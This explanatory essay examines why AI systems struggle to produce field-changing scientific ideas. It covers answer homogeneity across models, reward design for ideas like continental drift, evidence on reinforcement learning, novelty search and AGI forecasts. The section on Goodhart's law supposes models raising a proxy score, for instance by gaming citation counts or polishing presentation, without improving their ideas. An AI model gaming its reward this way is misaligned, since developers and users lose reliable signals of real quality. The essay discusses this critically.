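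The best-known measurements of this sameness come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot and chose 100 for their main test. They studied more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, each of which answered those 100 requests 50 times. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with identical answers scoring 1.

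When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues also tried a way of choosing tokens meant to increase variety, but 61 percent of pairs still scored above 0.8.

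These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same request should be. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs also scored above 0.8, so a high score often reflects a shared topic and format. But pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

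They also repeated the study's best-known example with 15 newer models, asking each 50 times for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5 percent compared time to a river. Others compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier, but much of this variety came from five models that often listed several metaphors. Of the answers that gave only one metaphor, 85 percent used a river. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

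Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of answers. Prompting could therefore help produce a wider range of invented notebooks, because models can already give unusual answers. But comparing time to a pickpocket isn't much like proposing a new theory of gravity, and a more varied set of ideas may not include any that are new to science.

Miessler (2025), in *Humans Need Entropy*, quotes Karpathy's remark that people collapse as models do, and that adults "end up revisiting the same thoughts" while children can still say shocking things. Science can survive this because scientists have had different lives and settle on different thoughts. Similarity between models is therefore more worrying than repetition within one. If many models tend toward the same ideas, a laboratory gains less variety by combining them than by hiring the same number of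 people.

A developer might use an AI judge to select the best invented notebooks, but this could reduce variety again, because the judge may keep one of several good notebooks and discard the rest. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of model answers and found that AI judges' ratings matched human ratings less closely for answers that people rated about equally good and for answers that people disagreed about.

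Machine-written proofs can add information that a model lacked, because a proof checker picks out the valid ones. An invented account of a revolution in an imaginary science can't be checked this way, because no experiment could show whether the new theory was right.

### Recording research as it happens

Recording real research would avoid some of these problems. Karpathy told Patel he wanted to add a record of how he built nanochat to the finished code, probably as a video. AI agents' work is easier to record, since software can save every command they run, including the ones that fail. A model would need continual learning to absorb such a record after training. Karpathy compares this to sleep, when he believes the brain turns the day's events into lasting changes. A model might do something similar by analyzing what happened, writing training examples about it and learning from them.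 This could teach models how ordinary projects go wrong, but the agents' logs would contain revolutionary ideas only if agents had already produced some.

Other researchers reconstruct the path between ideas from published papers. Shahhosseini and colleagues describe Chain of Ideas, a system that gives a language model a history of breakthroughs and what each depended on, and GoAI, which arranges ideas in a network. In one comparison, ideas from GoAI scored 3.83 for novelty, against 3.21 for Chain of Ideas and 2.44 for a model with an ordinary prompt. A record of how ideas led to one another seems to help models produce ideas that look newer. But these systems supply the history at run time instead of training on it, and that history mostly leaves out failures because it comes from published work.

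Developers have also tried training models to give answers that are novel or differ from one another. According to Shahhosseini and colleagues, these methods often do well in storytelling but have trouble in science, where a new idea also has to fit the facts.

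## Why revolutionary ideas are hard to reward

If a model can't learn from old texts how to overturn a field, a developer could try rewarding it for doing so. The reward would have to arrive soon enough to use in training, go to the right ideas and be hard to cheat. The model would also have to produce a revolutionary idea at least once before the developer could reward it.

### Decades without a verdict

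In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener told a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since drifted apart. He made the case at length in a 1915 book, pointing out that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together and that the same fossils turn up on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists disagreed, and speakers at a 1926 symposium in New York were largely hostile. Wegener died in 1930.

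The evidence that changed most geologists' minds came from the sea floor. In the early 1960s Harry Hess proposed that new crust forms along ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outward. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned that if Hess was right, the crust on either side of a ridge should carry matching magnetic stripes, because the earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time and cooling rock records its direction. Surveys found the stripes, and by the late 1960s, about 55 years after the Frankfurt lecture, most geologists accepted that continents move.

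Suppose a model had proposed continental drift in 1912, and its developer had based the reward on later expert opinion. In 1930 the reward would have been negative. By the late 1960s it would have been positive, but it would have been hard to say what it was for. Alfred Wegener, who actually proposed the idea, was right that the continents move but wrong about why, since the forces he suggested, from the tides and the earth's rotation, were far too weak. The experts' change of mind also depended on magnetometers that engineers had developed during the Second World War to find submarines, and nothing Wegener did had led to them.

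Credit assignment means working out which earlier choices deserve the reward. Training usually does this by averaging over many attempts. If one choice, such as comparing fossils across an ocean, raises the chance of eventual success from 50 to 51 percent, a developer would need about 20,000 careers with that choice and 20,000 without it to distinguish the effect from luck. Each career would take decades to grade, and there is only one history of geology to use as data. A value function could estimate the chance of success earlier, but it would first have to be trained on enough finished cases.

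Some revolutionary ideas can be tested quickly, as general relativity was against Mercury's orbit. A developer could reward only ideas like these, but the model would then learn to prefer them. In 1912, such a model would have had a reason to avoid continental drift, which could not be tested quickly.

### Judges who apply today's standards

To avoid the wait, a developer could ask experts to score each idea now, or train a model to predict their scores. But experts can reject an idea that later proves right, as happened with Wegener's theory of continental drift. The American geologist Rollin Chamberlin reported a colleague's remark that anyone who believed Wegener would have to forget seventy years of geology and start again. The critics also had good reasons for doubt, since nobody knew of a force strong enough to move a continent, and experts following a sensible scoring guide would have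 marked the theory down for that.

A low score does more than withhold praise, because training compares answers with one another. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula from GRPO, a widely used method. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

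Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. (A tiny constant in the denominator, left out here, prevents division by zero.)

Suppose a model in 1926 gives sixteen explanations of why Africa and South America share fossils. Fifteen say that animals crossed a land bridge that later sank, a standard view at the time, and a judge gives each of them 7 out of 10. One says that the continents drifted apart, and it gets 4. Training then computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives about +0.26 for each land-bridge answer and −3.87 for drift. If the judge had given drift 6.9, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Even a slight preference for the accepted view therefore makes training strongly penalize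 the rare answer.

If the developer told the judge to favor ideas that break with accepted views, the model would mainly learn to write confident nonsense, because most such ideas are wrong. It would be better for the judge to examine accepted views as strictly as new ones. Geologists already knew that continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor, so a land bridge could not simply sink, and Wegener made this argument himself. Using only the standards of 1926, a judge who looked for contradictions in every answer might have rated continental drift as highly as the land bridges, or higher.

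So a judge who applies current standards can sometimes see that the current theory fails to meet them. Judging a new idea is harder when it needs new standards, as Kuhn thought revolutions do. Reward models trained for scientific judgment have the same difficulty to the extent that they learn from past experts' verdicts. The model's own confidence would not help either because, as Yu and colleagues noted, it is especially unreliable for ideas unlike those in the model's training data.

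### Scores that rise without better ideas

A developer who can't measure the quality of an idea has to reward something that usually accompanies quality. Such a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Citations track influence fairly well while researchers are trying to do good work, but a system rewarded for citations could write surveys, split one result into five papers or stick to crowded topics. A novelty score based on how much a text differs from earlier papers would rise if the model combined two unrelated fields for no reason. A rubric that gives points for stating a testable prediction would also give them for a trivial one.

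The damage depends on how much of the score a model can change without improving the idea. Suppose that each proposal's score is its quality plus an unrelated amount for presentation, that both follow bell curves, and that presentation varies three times as widely as quality. Then

share of a higher score that reflects quality = 1² / (1² + 3²) = 1/10

A proposal that scores ten points above average is, on average, only one point better in quality. Training can further reduce the share of those extra points that reflects quality if polish is easier to learn than insight.

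Novelty scores seem especially easy to raise. Yu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which judges rated language models' research proposals as more novel than those by human experts. The models' proposals were less feasible and less varied, but a reward for novelty alone would still have scored them higher.

Even a reward for correct answers can rise for reasons that have little to do with better thinking. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) traces most of the gain from short training to formatting, and finds a modest improvement in reasoning with longer training. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined models that often reached the token limit before giving an answer. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, about 82 percent of the change after training came from how often the models finished within the limit. In both studies, training raised the score in whatever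 way was easiest to find, without any cheating. When a score only loosely reflects the quality of an idea, the easiest way to raise the score may have nothing to do with the idea.

### Waiting for a first success

Suppose the developer had a perfect judge that recognized a revolutionary idea at once. The model would still have to produce one. If each attempt has probability p of success, then

chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

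If an idea appears once in 100 million attempts, a million attempts have about a 1 percent chance of producing it. An even chance takes about 69 million attempts, and a 95 percent chance takes about 300 million. That many attempts might be feasible if each were one paragraph, but if each were a day of research, 10,000 copies of the model would need 19 years for an even chance.

The model learns nothing from its failures until one answer succeeds. Cai and colleagues show that when every answer in a group scores zero, the average is also zero, and so is every advantage. But if one answer in sixteen succeeds, its advantage is +3.87, as large as the push against drift in the earlier example. Reinforcement learning can quickly make a rare idea common once the idea has appeared and the judge has scored it as a success.

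Failures also carry very little information. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimated in a 2025 essay that a model gets between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour from reinforcement learning on long tasks than from pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail grade gives at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, for an episode that may run to thousands or even millions of tokens. The grade carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1 percent of the time, the average grade carries 0.08 bits. If it succeeds once in 100 million attempts, it needs about 3.6 million episodes to get one bit.

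Ord estimates only the amount of information, and some bits are more useful than others. Knowing that a proof is right may matter far more than knowing which synonym a writer chose. Developers can also get more than one bit from an episode, for example by scoring each part of a task.

Rewarding each step toward an idea, rather than only the finished idea, could make a model far more likely to reach it. Suppose an idea needs four steps, and the model gets each one right 1 percent of the time. It will get all four right once in 100 million attempts, on average. If rewarding each step raises its success rate to 50 percent, the model will get all four right once in 16 attempts. But the developer would have to know what the steps were, or at least recognize each one as progress.

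### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If training can reward only what a model already does occasionally, reinforcement learning may just make existing abilities more reliable. The best-known evidence for this is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. Each model tried each problem k times, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@k. Pass@1 shows how reliable a model is, while pass@256 shows what it can solve when given many tries.

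The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of them in 128 attempts than its trained version. During another training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

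Training can make a model more reliable while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50 percent of attempts and another in 2 percent. Training raises the first rate to 95 percent and lowers the second to zero, so average pass@1 rises from 26 to 47.5 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

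Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They also found that a model could solve more problems after training on worked solutions from a stronger model. So these base models could learn new ways of reasoning, but reinforcement learning hadn't produced any. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would.

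One reply is that longer training does help. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) cites work in which prolonged reinforcement learning expanded what a model could solve, specifically on puzzles where the base model was weak. The paper then tests this with programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old game about sorting robots, rewritten in a newly invented programming language. On one family of puzzles, a model with four billion parameters never succeeded in 128 attempts. Training with a pass-or-fail reward produced no improvement, as the advantage formula predicts.

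Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. With partial credit alone, the model completely solved almost none of the puzzles. But when they switched back to pass or fail, its success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 training steps, then improved suddenly, and the model ended up solving every test puzzle. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can take a small model well past what its base version could do in any reasonable number of tries.

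On a harder family of puzzles, though, partial credit never led to a complete solution. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls and tested it on three kinds of new problem, loosely based on Boden's three kinds of creativity. On some problems that combined skills it had learned separately, the model's success rate rose from almost zero to between 60 and 70 percent. On problems they called transformative, such as simulating a ball that repeats the same path forever, it stayed near zero. These problems are far more modest than changing the rules of a science. The model also had no practice on them, so the result shows poor transfer rather than an inability to learn.

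Cai and colleagues found problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's worked solutions to about twenty of them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But this method needs worked solutions, and nobody can write those for a revolutionary idea that hasn't been discovered yet.

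The newest results mostly support Yue and colleagues, with exceptions where the base model is weak. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that training usually lowered the share of mathematics problems a model could solve in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task the base model solved 3.8 percent of the time, training raised the share of problems solvable in 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent. They also had a language model sort solutions by strategy, and 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's sixteen answers to the same question. This is limited evidence that training produced new strategies, because a strategy the base model uses 2 percent of the time has about a 72 percent chance of not appearing in sixteen answers.

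Yang compared twenty publicly released models with the versions they started from and looked for problems that the trained model solved but the earlier version got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting the problems that only the earlier version solved, these added at most 2.1 percentage points to the trained models' scores. The trained model solved 144 physics problems that the earlier version had missed, but just 3.5 percent of these successes held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a small model solved 29 school mathematics problems after training that it had missed before, but its base version could solve all 29 within 64 tries.

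The trained models may differ from their base versions in only a small share of their token choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed. Replacing about 4 percent of the tokens recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training. With 256 attempts per problem, this combination solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model alone, so it kept some of the variety that training had removed.

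*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that a trained model's strategies come from what it learned before reinforcement learning. In one experiment, some models first learned to reason only forward or only backward through a problem, while another learned both but chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught the last model to choose the better strategy for each problem. The others leveled off at around 50 or 60 percent accuracy on the harder problems because they had no second strategy to choose.

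These studies used small open models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, and some of the training was short, with Cheng and colleagues training for only 200 steps. The results may therefore not hold for the largest companies' models. But they do show that ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems often reduces variety, so it may be poorly suited to finding rare ideas.

Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more frequent is also less clear than it looks. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in a sense the base model already contains every idea. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Raising an idea's probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000 only makes it more frequent, but a laboratory that would almost certainly never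 have seen the idea would then see it every day. For revolutionary ideas, the important question is whether anything rewards the model along the way.

### When the path does not look like progress

Partial credit helps when a half-right answer is a step toward a right one. Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist who studies open-ended search, thinks this is usually not true of ambitious goals. The steps that lead to them, which he calls stepping stones, tend not to resemble the goal, so people who reward only visible progress will discard them. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) illustrates his view with YouTube, which began as a video dating site.

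Stanley and Joel Lehman tested the idea in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary program kept the best networks and varied them. In one version, the best networks were those whose robots finished closest to the exit. In the other, called novelty search, they were those whose robots finished somewhere new:

novelty = average distance from the robot's final position to the nearest final positions of other robots

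Both versions found the exit of a moderately difficult maze in every run. The search for the goal took 56,334 trials on average, and novelty search took 18,274. In a harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the search for the goal in only 3. That maze had dead ends close to the exit, while the real route first led away from it. The search for the goal scored robots by how close they got to the exit, so it kept breeding robots that got stuck in the dead ends. Novelty search didn't reward robots for reaching a dead end that earlier robots had already reached.

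The usual objection is that a search for novelty alone will wander. In these experiments, the walls helped by limiting the new places a robot could go. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, novelty search usually failed too, because robots could keep finding new places outside. Science has no such boundary, and there are endless new theories that are false or pointless. Lehman and Stanley had also chosen to judge novelty by a robot's final position. If they had counted every different wiggle along the way, robots could have kept doing new things without leaving the first corridor.

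Budd and Scarfe report that a team led by Tim Rocktäschel of Google DeepMind has tried to define open-endedness in a way that excludes noise. Under this definition, an open-ended system keeps producing things that an observer can't predict in advance, but that become more predictable as the observer sees more of the system's history. Static on a screen doesn't qualify because it never becomes more predictable. An elaborate invented mythology could qualify, though, so the definition doesn't separate true ideas from false ones. Budd and Scarfe argue that creativity also needs constraints, and that people get them from understanding how a domain fits together, while present AI systems need someone else to supply them.

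Stanley's examples are also skewed toward successes. People remember that YouTube began as a dating site because it succeeded, and most failed dating sites weren't stepping stones to anything. The history of continental drift supports his argument better, since the engineers who built magnetometers to find submarines weren't trying to explain the continents. But it took geologists who cared about that question to see what the magnetic stripes on the seafloor meant. Einstein likewise used geometry that mathematicians had developed for other reasons, and he needed it because he had spent years pursuing a definite goal. These cases suggest that stepping stones can come from work with unrelated aims, but that someone with a goal still has to recognize their use.

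The more successful systems since then combine variety with a goal. Go-Explore, which Lehman and Stanley helped develop, records the different situations it has reached in a game, returns to promising ones and explores from there. It far outscored earlier programs on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with so few rewards that some standard methods had scored nothing.

Yu and colleagues' system for scientific design also combines the two, since its language model supplies variety and its statistical model keeps the search on its goal. They use "exploring" to mean testing uncertain candidates that a system can already describe, and "discovery" to mean bringing in kinds of candidate it could not reach before. When asked to improve a program that trains a neural network, the system reduced the network's prediction error by about 2.4 times as much as a language model working alone. In molecule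 design, it scored 62 percent better than the language model on a combined measure of several goals.

People had chosen how to score candidates in each of these tasks, so even a strange one could be shown to work within hours or days. A search for a new theory of the continents would have had to keep an equally strange candidate through half a century of low scores.

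## The view that no separate breakthrough is needed

Scientists who change a field have the same kind of brain as everyone else and spend most of their careers on ordinary research. That makes it plausible that field-changing ideas come from ordinary abilities, and that AI will produce such ideas as its existing abilities improve. Some people who doubt this still expect general intelligence soon, because they think engineers will find whatever is missing.

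### Creativity as recombination

One old theory holds that a new idea is a combination of old ideas that somebody recognized as worth keeping. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that invention consists in making the few useful combinations and avoiding the useless ones. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell compared creative thought to evolution, describing it as blind variation followed by selective retention. Sutton's three steps closely resemble Campbell's account. If the theory is right, machines need to get better at generating ideas and at filtering them, and developers are already working on both.

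The theory seems to cover more than Boden's combinational creativity. She counts Kekulé's benzene ring as transformational creativity, but chemists already knew about carbon chains, and the idea of a ring was familiar. In mathematics, a new concept is usually defined using older ones. For example, the nineteenth-century definition of a limit, which made calculus rigorous, uses only numbers, distances and inequalities.

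Good combinations of ideas are hard to find because there are so many bad ones. A field with 10,000 established ideas has about 50 million pairs of them and 167 billion triples. A researcher who spent one minute on each pair would need more than 400 working years. A machine could get through the pairs, but it would also need a very accurate filter, because good ideas are so rare that even a small error rate would let through many more bad ones.

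Cao, of Unreasonable Labs, thinks people also change the concepts they work with. Transformer reports his view that the mind keeps revising a graph of linked concepts, and that this may be how our ancestors arrived at numbers and entropy. A language model with fixed parameters can't do this, but it can write down a definition and use the new term for the rest of a project. It isn't clear how much is lost by working this way.

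A more serious problem is that the theory can be true but uninformative. Every book is a combination of letters, for example, but that doesn't explain how to write one. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ twenty-word sequences. One of them may state the next theory of physics, but nobody will find it by trying them. The theory is useful only when the pieces are large enough to make the search feasible, and even then someone has to pick the right ones.

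A recent example offers evidence for both sides. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. His letter, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, but Alpöge says he set that course himself. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), a survey of that month's results, also concludes that people still supply the initial strategies.

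### Jumps that look gradual up close

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. When several people reach the same idea at about the same time, the state of their field is probably a large part of the reason.

Special relativity built on earlier work. By 1904 Lorentz had published the equations that relate one moving observer's distances and times to another's, and Poincaré had discussed how to synchronize distant clocks with light signals. The transformer also had predecessors. Translation programs had used attention, a method of weighing how much different words matter to one another, for about three years before a team at Google built the transformer by removing most of the older machinery around it. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof also starts from an earlier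 result, which OpenAI announced on October 6, and ends 41 days later.

A skeptic can accept all of this and still argue that Lorentz, who had the equations but kept the ether, missed the revolutionary step of giving it up, however small that step looks on paper. Historians also identify predecessors after they know which ideas succeeded, and tend to leave out other ideas that looked equally promising at the time.

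Still, the history means a machine would need a smaller leap. If most of the way to a new theory is ordinary research, a system that was good at ordinary research could get as far as Lorentz did. It would then need one more unlikely step, which it could attempt many times.

### Whether general intelligence includes genius

Elon Musk has objected that Hassabis's standard for AGI really describes superintelligence, because almost no human comes up with a new theory of physics. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, put the same objection to Hassabis at Davos in January. Hassabis replied "of course not", because individual people have come up with new theories, which shows that the human brain can do it, though rarely. He reserves "superintelligence" for what no human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

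Hassabis still wants one system that could match Einstein in physics, Picasso in painting and elite athletes in controlling a body. Some human has each ability on his list, but no one has ever had them all. In his defense, all the copies of a model share the same parameters, so a model is in some ways more like a species than a person. If so, a field-changing idea from one copy in a million should be credited to the whole model, just as Einstein's ideas are credited to the human brain.

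Musk's own usage is at least as demanding. Molla writes in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI* that Musk typically uses "AGI" for technology smarter than the smartest human.

Other definitions don't require genius. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the standard at a well-educated adult and applies the tests that psychologists use on people, so a system can pass without changing a field. The systems of 2025 still didn't pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that this standard requires a match across the whole range of abilities, and that systems with excellent knowledge had critical weaknesses elsewhere, especially in storing long-term memories. Even without genius in the definition, a system would still need continual learning, which some skeptics think requires its own breakthrough.

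In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) think that AI has already met a reasonable standard. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first tier includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the second includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. Revolutionary breakthroughs belong to the third, superhuman tier, which few humans reach. Chen, Belkin and colleagues judge that leading language models already meet the first two.

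However, comparing AI with ordinary people doesn't always favor AI. When Musk greeted the Riemann proof as the arrival of superintelligence, LeCun replied that there was still no fully self-driving car, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, and that no robot could come close to an untrained 8-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes a reader who answered that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. But Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, which Transformer estimates is equal to hundreds of human lifetimes.

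*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human standards altogether, arguing that human cognition isn't general either. It favors measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. That measure doesn't require a system to found a new physics, but LeCun's examples would count heavily against present systems.

### How long a new paradigm would take

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, doesn't depend on whether language models can become AGI. Alexander objects to the inference from "AGI needs a new paradigm" to "AGI is too far off to worry about". He asks how much of a new paradigm it would need, and lists the landmarks on the way to today's models:

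- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers of units
- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the transformer and language models
- 2022: chatbots trained on human feedback
- 2024: chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers

Alexander treats these as branches of an evolutionary tree and asks where AGI would split off from language models. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. LeCun's approach would branch off after deep learning but before language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, would combine deep learning with something else.

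Chain of thought weakens the case that general intelligence needs a discontinuous breakthrough. It was a new idea, but developers added it to existing systems, and progress continued. A skeptic who counts it as a breakthrough has to accept that breakthroughs can arrive every few years, while one who calls it a refinement has to explain why another refinement like it couldn't supply the missing ability.

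To estimate the wait for something bigger, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will last about as long again. The transformer has gone nine years without a successor of equal importance, so he expects one in about nine more. For an idea as big as deep learning, the figure is sixteen. A standard version of the rule says that if the last such idea came a years ago,

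chance of another within t years = t / (a + t)

The chance is one half when t equals a, and one quarter when t is a third of a. This gives Alexander's figures of a 25 percent chance of another breakthrough like the transformer within three years, and the same chance of another like deep learning within about five. He says that people who expect language models to be enough for AGI forecast it on about the same schedule.

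Skeptics can use the formula just as well, because it also gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance as important as the transformer, and more than 48 years for one as important as deep learning. Alexander's own list has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010. The next big idea might also match the transformer in importance without supplying what AGI lacks.

Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the formula suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown fast. If research effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and keeps doing so, the field will do as much work in the next three years as in the past nine. But if the next advance takes eight times as much work as the field has done since 2017, the wait is nine years again. He acknowledges that ideas may get harder to find, but says that in most fields the growing number of researchers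 roughly makes up for it.

He also expects little delay between inventing a method and using it. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers for it. But a new method might need something else they lack, such as data. According to the publication Transformer, developers of world models want first-person video of everyday tasks, which is much scarcer than text, so startups are paying people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey builds world models, compares today's world models to GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

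Alexander's other argument doesn't depend on how long a new paradigm would take to arrive. He thinks new paradigms have mattered because they let scaling continue after an old method stopped improving with more computation. Language models still improve with scale, so companies have little reason to risk replacing them. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have, and then scaling will resume where it left off. He would therefore forecast AI by extending the present trend, even if language models never become AGI.

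This assumes that one of the existing proposals will work. Researchers have studied continual learning for decades, and in January Hassabis told Kantrowitz that no one had solved it, although his company was working very hard on it. Also, if no benchmark measures the ability to change a field, extending existing trends won't show when AI will gain it.

### AI systems that look for the missing piece

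Scaling might also produce the missing idea indirectly. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Convergent Research, told Transformer that a scaled-up model might invent a way to solve continual learning "because it's a researcher". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, is much more confident. He wrote after the Riemann proof that models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*.

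Even if the missing piece is the ability to have field-changing ideas, an AI might find it without already having that ability, because a process can produce an ability it lacks. Evolution produced human scientists through mutation and selection, without any understanding. An AI could similarly try thousands of changes to a learning method and keep the ones that work, guided by quick checks such as how well a small model predicts text.

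But evolution took billions of years, and quick checks favor ideas that help immediately. A method that helped only at large scale, or after months of learning on the job, would do badly in a short test. Marblestone himself doubts that AI will find the missing piece soon, because he thinks language models will struggle to get outside the current paradigm. Transformer notes that other people are betting on automated AI researchers within a year or two.

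If Marblestone's doubt is right, automation could still shorten the wait. People could choose an unpromising-looking direction and leave the experiments to AI.

### Missing pieces and short forecasts

Hassabis holds the best-known middle position. He told Kantrowitz that AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs. But he is sure that large models like today's will be a key component, and he rejects LeCun's view that they are a dead end. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports another interview, in which he said that several major advances were still necessary and that there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years.

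*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these claims are inconsistent. Hassabis doesn't seem sure that his list of missing abilities is complete, and the problems on it are old. Hierarchical planning, which breaks a plan into smaller plans, was a research topic in the early 1990s. The post suggests forecasting each missing ability separately, which it says would probably lead most people to expect AGI later.

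How much later AGI arrives depends on how closely the problems are linked. Suppose AGI needs five new abilities, and each has a 50 percent chance of arriving within five years. The chance of getting all five in time is about 3 percent if they are independent, but 50 percent if a single advance would supply them all. Hassabis's view seems closer to the second case, since he expects one or two breakthroughs to be enough.

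His own forecasts have moved around. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, contrasts the date he gave at Stanford this spring, about 2030, with the later dates he had given at Davos. Marcus accepts Hassabis's definition, sides with the slower forecast and expects no AGI this decade. In February, as Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports, Hassabis gave a range between the two. With the forecast quoted in the forum post and two from Tom's Guide, the sequence is:

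| When Hassabis spoke | His forecast | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably 3 to 5 years | 2028 to 2030 |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |
| February 2026 | 5 to 8 years | 2031 to 2034 |
| Spring 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 |

Tom's Guide describes Hassabis's estimates as increasingly aggressive. They have been over the past year, but his latest dates are close to those he gave in January 2025. He also hasn't made the goal easier. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) notes that he still illustrates it with his Einstein test.

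Whether AGI needs a breakthrough and whether it is far off are separate questions. Marcus says that it needs one and is far off. Hassabis thinks it probably needs one but expects AGI soon. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, expects AGI within a couple of years and is betting on a single model architecture for everything, according to R&D World. Someone could also think that present methods are enough but that building the necessary chips and power plants will take decades.

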